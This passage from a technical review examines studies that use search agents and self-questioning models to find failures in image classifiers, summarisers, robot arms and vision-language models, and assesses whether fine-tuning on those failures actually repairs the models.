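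The agent's total reward fell from 13,585 to −10,077 on BART and from 115,317 to −276,394 on T5, which Sagar and colleagues interpret as an improvement in BLEU, the score for overlap with a human summary. But the reward for the broad search, (1 − BLEU) × length, cannot be negative, and the reward for the step-by-step search, (1 − BLEU) minus the number of steps, cannot be positive once the agent has taken a step. Neither formula can produce both a positive and a negative total, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the summaries improved. The fine-tuning also used ordinary pairs of texts and summaries, which might have improved the summaries without any search.

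For the image classifiers, the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer, which turns the features found by earlier layers into a label. If darkness keeps the earlier layers from detecting a penguin's outline, the final layer cannot restore it. The search found fewer failures after fine-tuning, with the smallest change for EfficientNet, the most accurate of the three. EfficientNet's new peak was also lower than its old one.

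AlexNet improved little, and the agent's total reward on it rose. Sagar and colleagues explain that AlexNet fails in so many places that repairing one of them barely helps. The number of failures can fall while the reward rises, because one mistake at a probability of 0.95 can earn the agent more reward than two at 0.8.

### Measuring how far the map moved

To measure how much fine-tuning changed a map, Sagar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In the invented example below, a classifier labels 1,000 photographs at each of three darkness settings. Moving the whole distribution by one setting gives a distance of 1.

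| Model | Failures, no darkening | Failures, medium | Failures, strong | Total failures | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Failures moved | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Failures moved and multiplied | 50 | 350 | 100 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Failures cut by 90% everywhere | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

In the second and third rows of figures, half of the distribution moves by one setting, so both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, although one model fails five times as often as the other. The best repair has a distance of 0 because it leaves the shares unchanged. The distance therefore measures how far failures moved, and a developer also needs the totals to know whether there are fewer of them.

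For classifiers, the researchers calculated the distance at different radii around the top of the map. EfficientNet's figure was 3.40 at a radius of 1 and at most 0.14 further out, which they take as a sign that its failures are concentrated in a small area. The scale of these figures is unclear. One of ResNet50's figures is 13.99, but if the radius counts grid steps, two points within a radius of 1 are at most two steps apart, so even a squared distance could not exceed 4.

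The measure is harder to justify for the summarisers, because there is no natural distance between deleting a word and repeating one. If any two different edits were a distance of 1 apart, BART's result of 0.00089 would mean that less than a thousandth of the distribution moved. That could change the top edit only if the old and new top edits had been within 0.2 percentage points of each other beforehand, so the new peak would reflect a near tie more than a successful repair.

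### Removed or displaced?

A successful repair can move the peak, the category with the highest failure rate, without making any other category worse. Suppose a generator fails on 50% of prompts about artists, 40% about scientists and 30% about professors. If fine-tuning lowers the rate for artists to 10% and leaves the others unchanged, scientists become the new peak and the average falls from 40% to 27%. Scientists also become the peak if the rates change to 10%, 60% and 50%, but the average stays at 40%. The 2024 study mainly reports where the peak moved, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

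Measuring the failure rate on the whole grid would test the repair. With 40 photographs per combination, the overall rate would have a standard error of less than 1 percentage point. The photographs should be new, because a model can learn the right answers for its training examples without handling similar ones any better.

The developer should also train a new agent against the repaired model. An agent trained on the old model will keep looking where that model was weak and could miss new weaknesses. Xu and colleagues' question writer similarly became too specialised in its own target. The small trial that retrained a debiased version of Stable Diffusion on biased prompts ran new searches afterwards.

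The repaired model should still do well on ordinary inputs. Sagar and colleagues used a low learning rate to protect the classifiers' accuracy, but they do not report that accuracy after fine-tuning. Comparing the repaired model with a second copy, fine-tuned for just as long on randomly chosen inputs, would show whether the search contributed anything beyond extra training.

### Training robots on their failures

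Later work on robots provides better evidence that found failures are useful for training. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to find conditions, such as lighting and table colour, in which a robot arm fails. The agent learned from recorded successes and failures, so it did not need a new robot trial at every step of its search. They then fine-tuned an object-lifting model on the failures the agent ranked highest.

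Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%, which would not have happened if the failures had merely moved among the tested conditions. Fine-tuning on one to four failures gave 71–80%, and using all known failures gave 85.5%, despite requiring 9.0 GB of data instead of 1.3 GB. However, the 85.5% result comes from all failures according to the paper's table but from randomly selected ones according to its text, and beating a random selection would be less impressive.

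Zhao and colleagues tested whether repairs carry over to new scenes. They fine-tuned three robot models on scenes from Q-DEG, their search for varied failures, and kept 20% of the scenes for testing. In each training scene, the robot learned to imitate its own shortest successful attempt, which is why the search looks for scenes where the robot sometimes succeeds. The researchers also mixed in some of the original training data to limit forgetting.

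They tested the models on scenes from Q-DEG and from two simpler searches, one random and one that only maximised failure (CMA-ES). They also reran the original models, so bad luck during the search does not exaggerate the gains. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST, before | π0-FAST, after | OpenVLA-OFT, before | OpenVLA-OFT, after | π0.5, before | π0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
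| Ordinary tasks | 96.8 | 89.6 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 98.4 | 95.6 |
| Random search | 29.2 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 88.1 |
| CMA-ES | 27.9 | 29.8 | 45.8 | 75.8 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| Q-DEG | 54.8 | 56.1 | 47.2 | 69.1 | 38.0 | 81.8 |

All three models improved on the difficult scenes from every search, including the two searches that supplied no training data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removed some failures. But the gains were uneven. The π0.5 model gained 44 points on Q-DEG's scenes but only 3 on those from CMA-ES. π0-FAST gained 1 point on Q-DEG's scenes and lost 7 on ordinary tasks.

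Training on failures can also make a model worse. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on scenes from CMA-ES instead, its success rate fell from 27.9% to 24.8% on new scenes from the same search and from 54.8% to 36.9% on Q-DEG's scenes. The researchers suggest that a lack of variety in the training scenes may explain the drops.

A test with a real robot arm compared two versions of π0.5 that had received equally long extra training, one on Q-DEG's scenes and the other on ordinary demonstrations. The version trained on Q-DEG's scenes moved to the correct bowl more consistently. But all the test scenes in the simulator came from searches against the original models. New searches against the repaired models could still find failures that fine-tuning introduced.

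### Vision-language models that ask and answer

Jain and colleagues ask how newly found failures could help improve a VLM, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues trained their target models on the failures they found. The closest evidence comes from work in which a questioner and an answering model improve together.

*VisPlay* alternates between training two copies of the same VLM, one that asks questions and one that answers them. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the answering model's attempts at a question agree, so it is trained to find questions the answering model is uncertain about rather than known mistakes. The answering model then trains on questions where 25–75% of its attempts agree, using its most common answer as the label, with no human check.

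The researchers tested the answering model from each round on questions from every round, all about the same 200 images. After three rounds of training, its accuracy had risen from 39% to 49% on first-round questions and from 36% to 45% on third-round questions. However, as the questions became harder, the estimated accuracy of the labels fell from 72% to 61% by the third round.

*VisPlay* also reports scores on seven existing benchmarks. Several of its published averages do not match those scores, so the table below gives averages recalculated from the scores. The middle column shows results for an answering model trained on questions from an untrained questioner.

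| Model | Before training | With untrained questioner | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 46.1 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 45.8 | 51.3 |

For all three models, training the questioner gave better results than leaving it untrained. But MiMo-VL-7B ended slightly below where it started, although its published average rises from 43.6 to 45.7. Some of the 3B model's gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Its score on a yes/no hallucination test rose from 32.8%, which is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, to 90.5%.

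Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner*, trained the same VLM to ask and answer questions, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model proposes questions, and the original version of the model rewrites them to be harder and discards those that are unclear or no harder than before. They tested three models. After two rounds, average accuracy on existing benchmarks rose by 2.1 points for one model and 1.0 for another, and fell by 0.2 for the third.

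To isolate the effect of the questions, the researchers trained the 3B model on two sets, one written by the original questioner and one by the improved questioner. GPT-5.4 answered the questions in both. Average accuracy was 63.3% with the improved questioner's set and 61.9% with the original's. Almost all of the difference came from one test of three-dimensional understanding, where accuracy was 75.6% instead of 69.3%. On the other four tests, the results were within 1 point of each other.

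Neither project selected questions because the model had answered them wrongly. Jain and colleagues' questioner could supply such questions. A developer could add checked answers, train the target on them, and compare the result with training on the same number of questions from the untrained questioner. The developer could then train a new questioner against the repaired target and give it new photographs to see how many failures remain.
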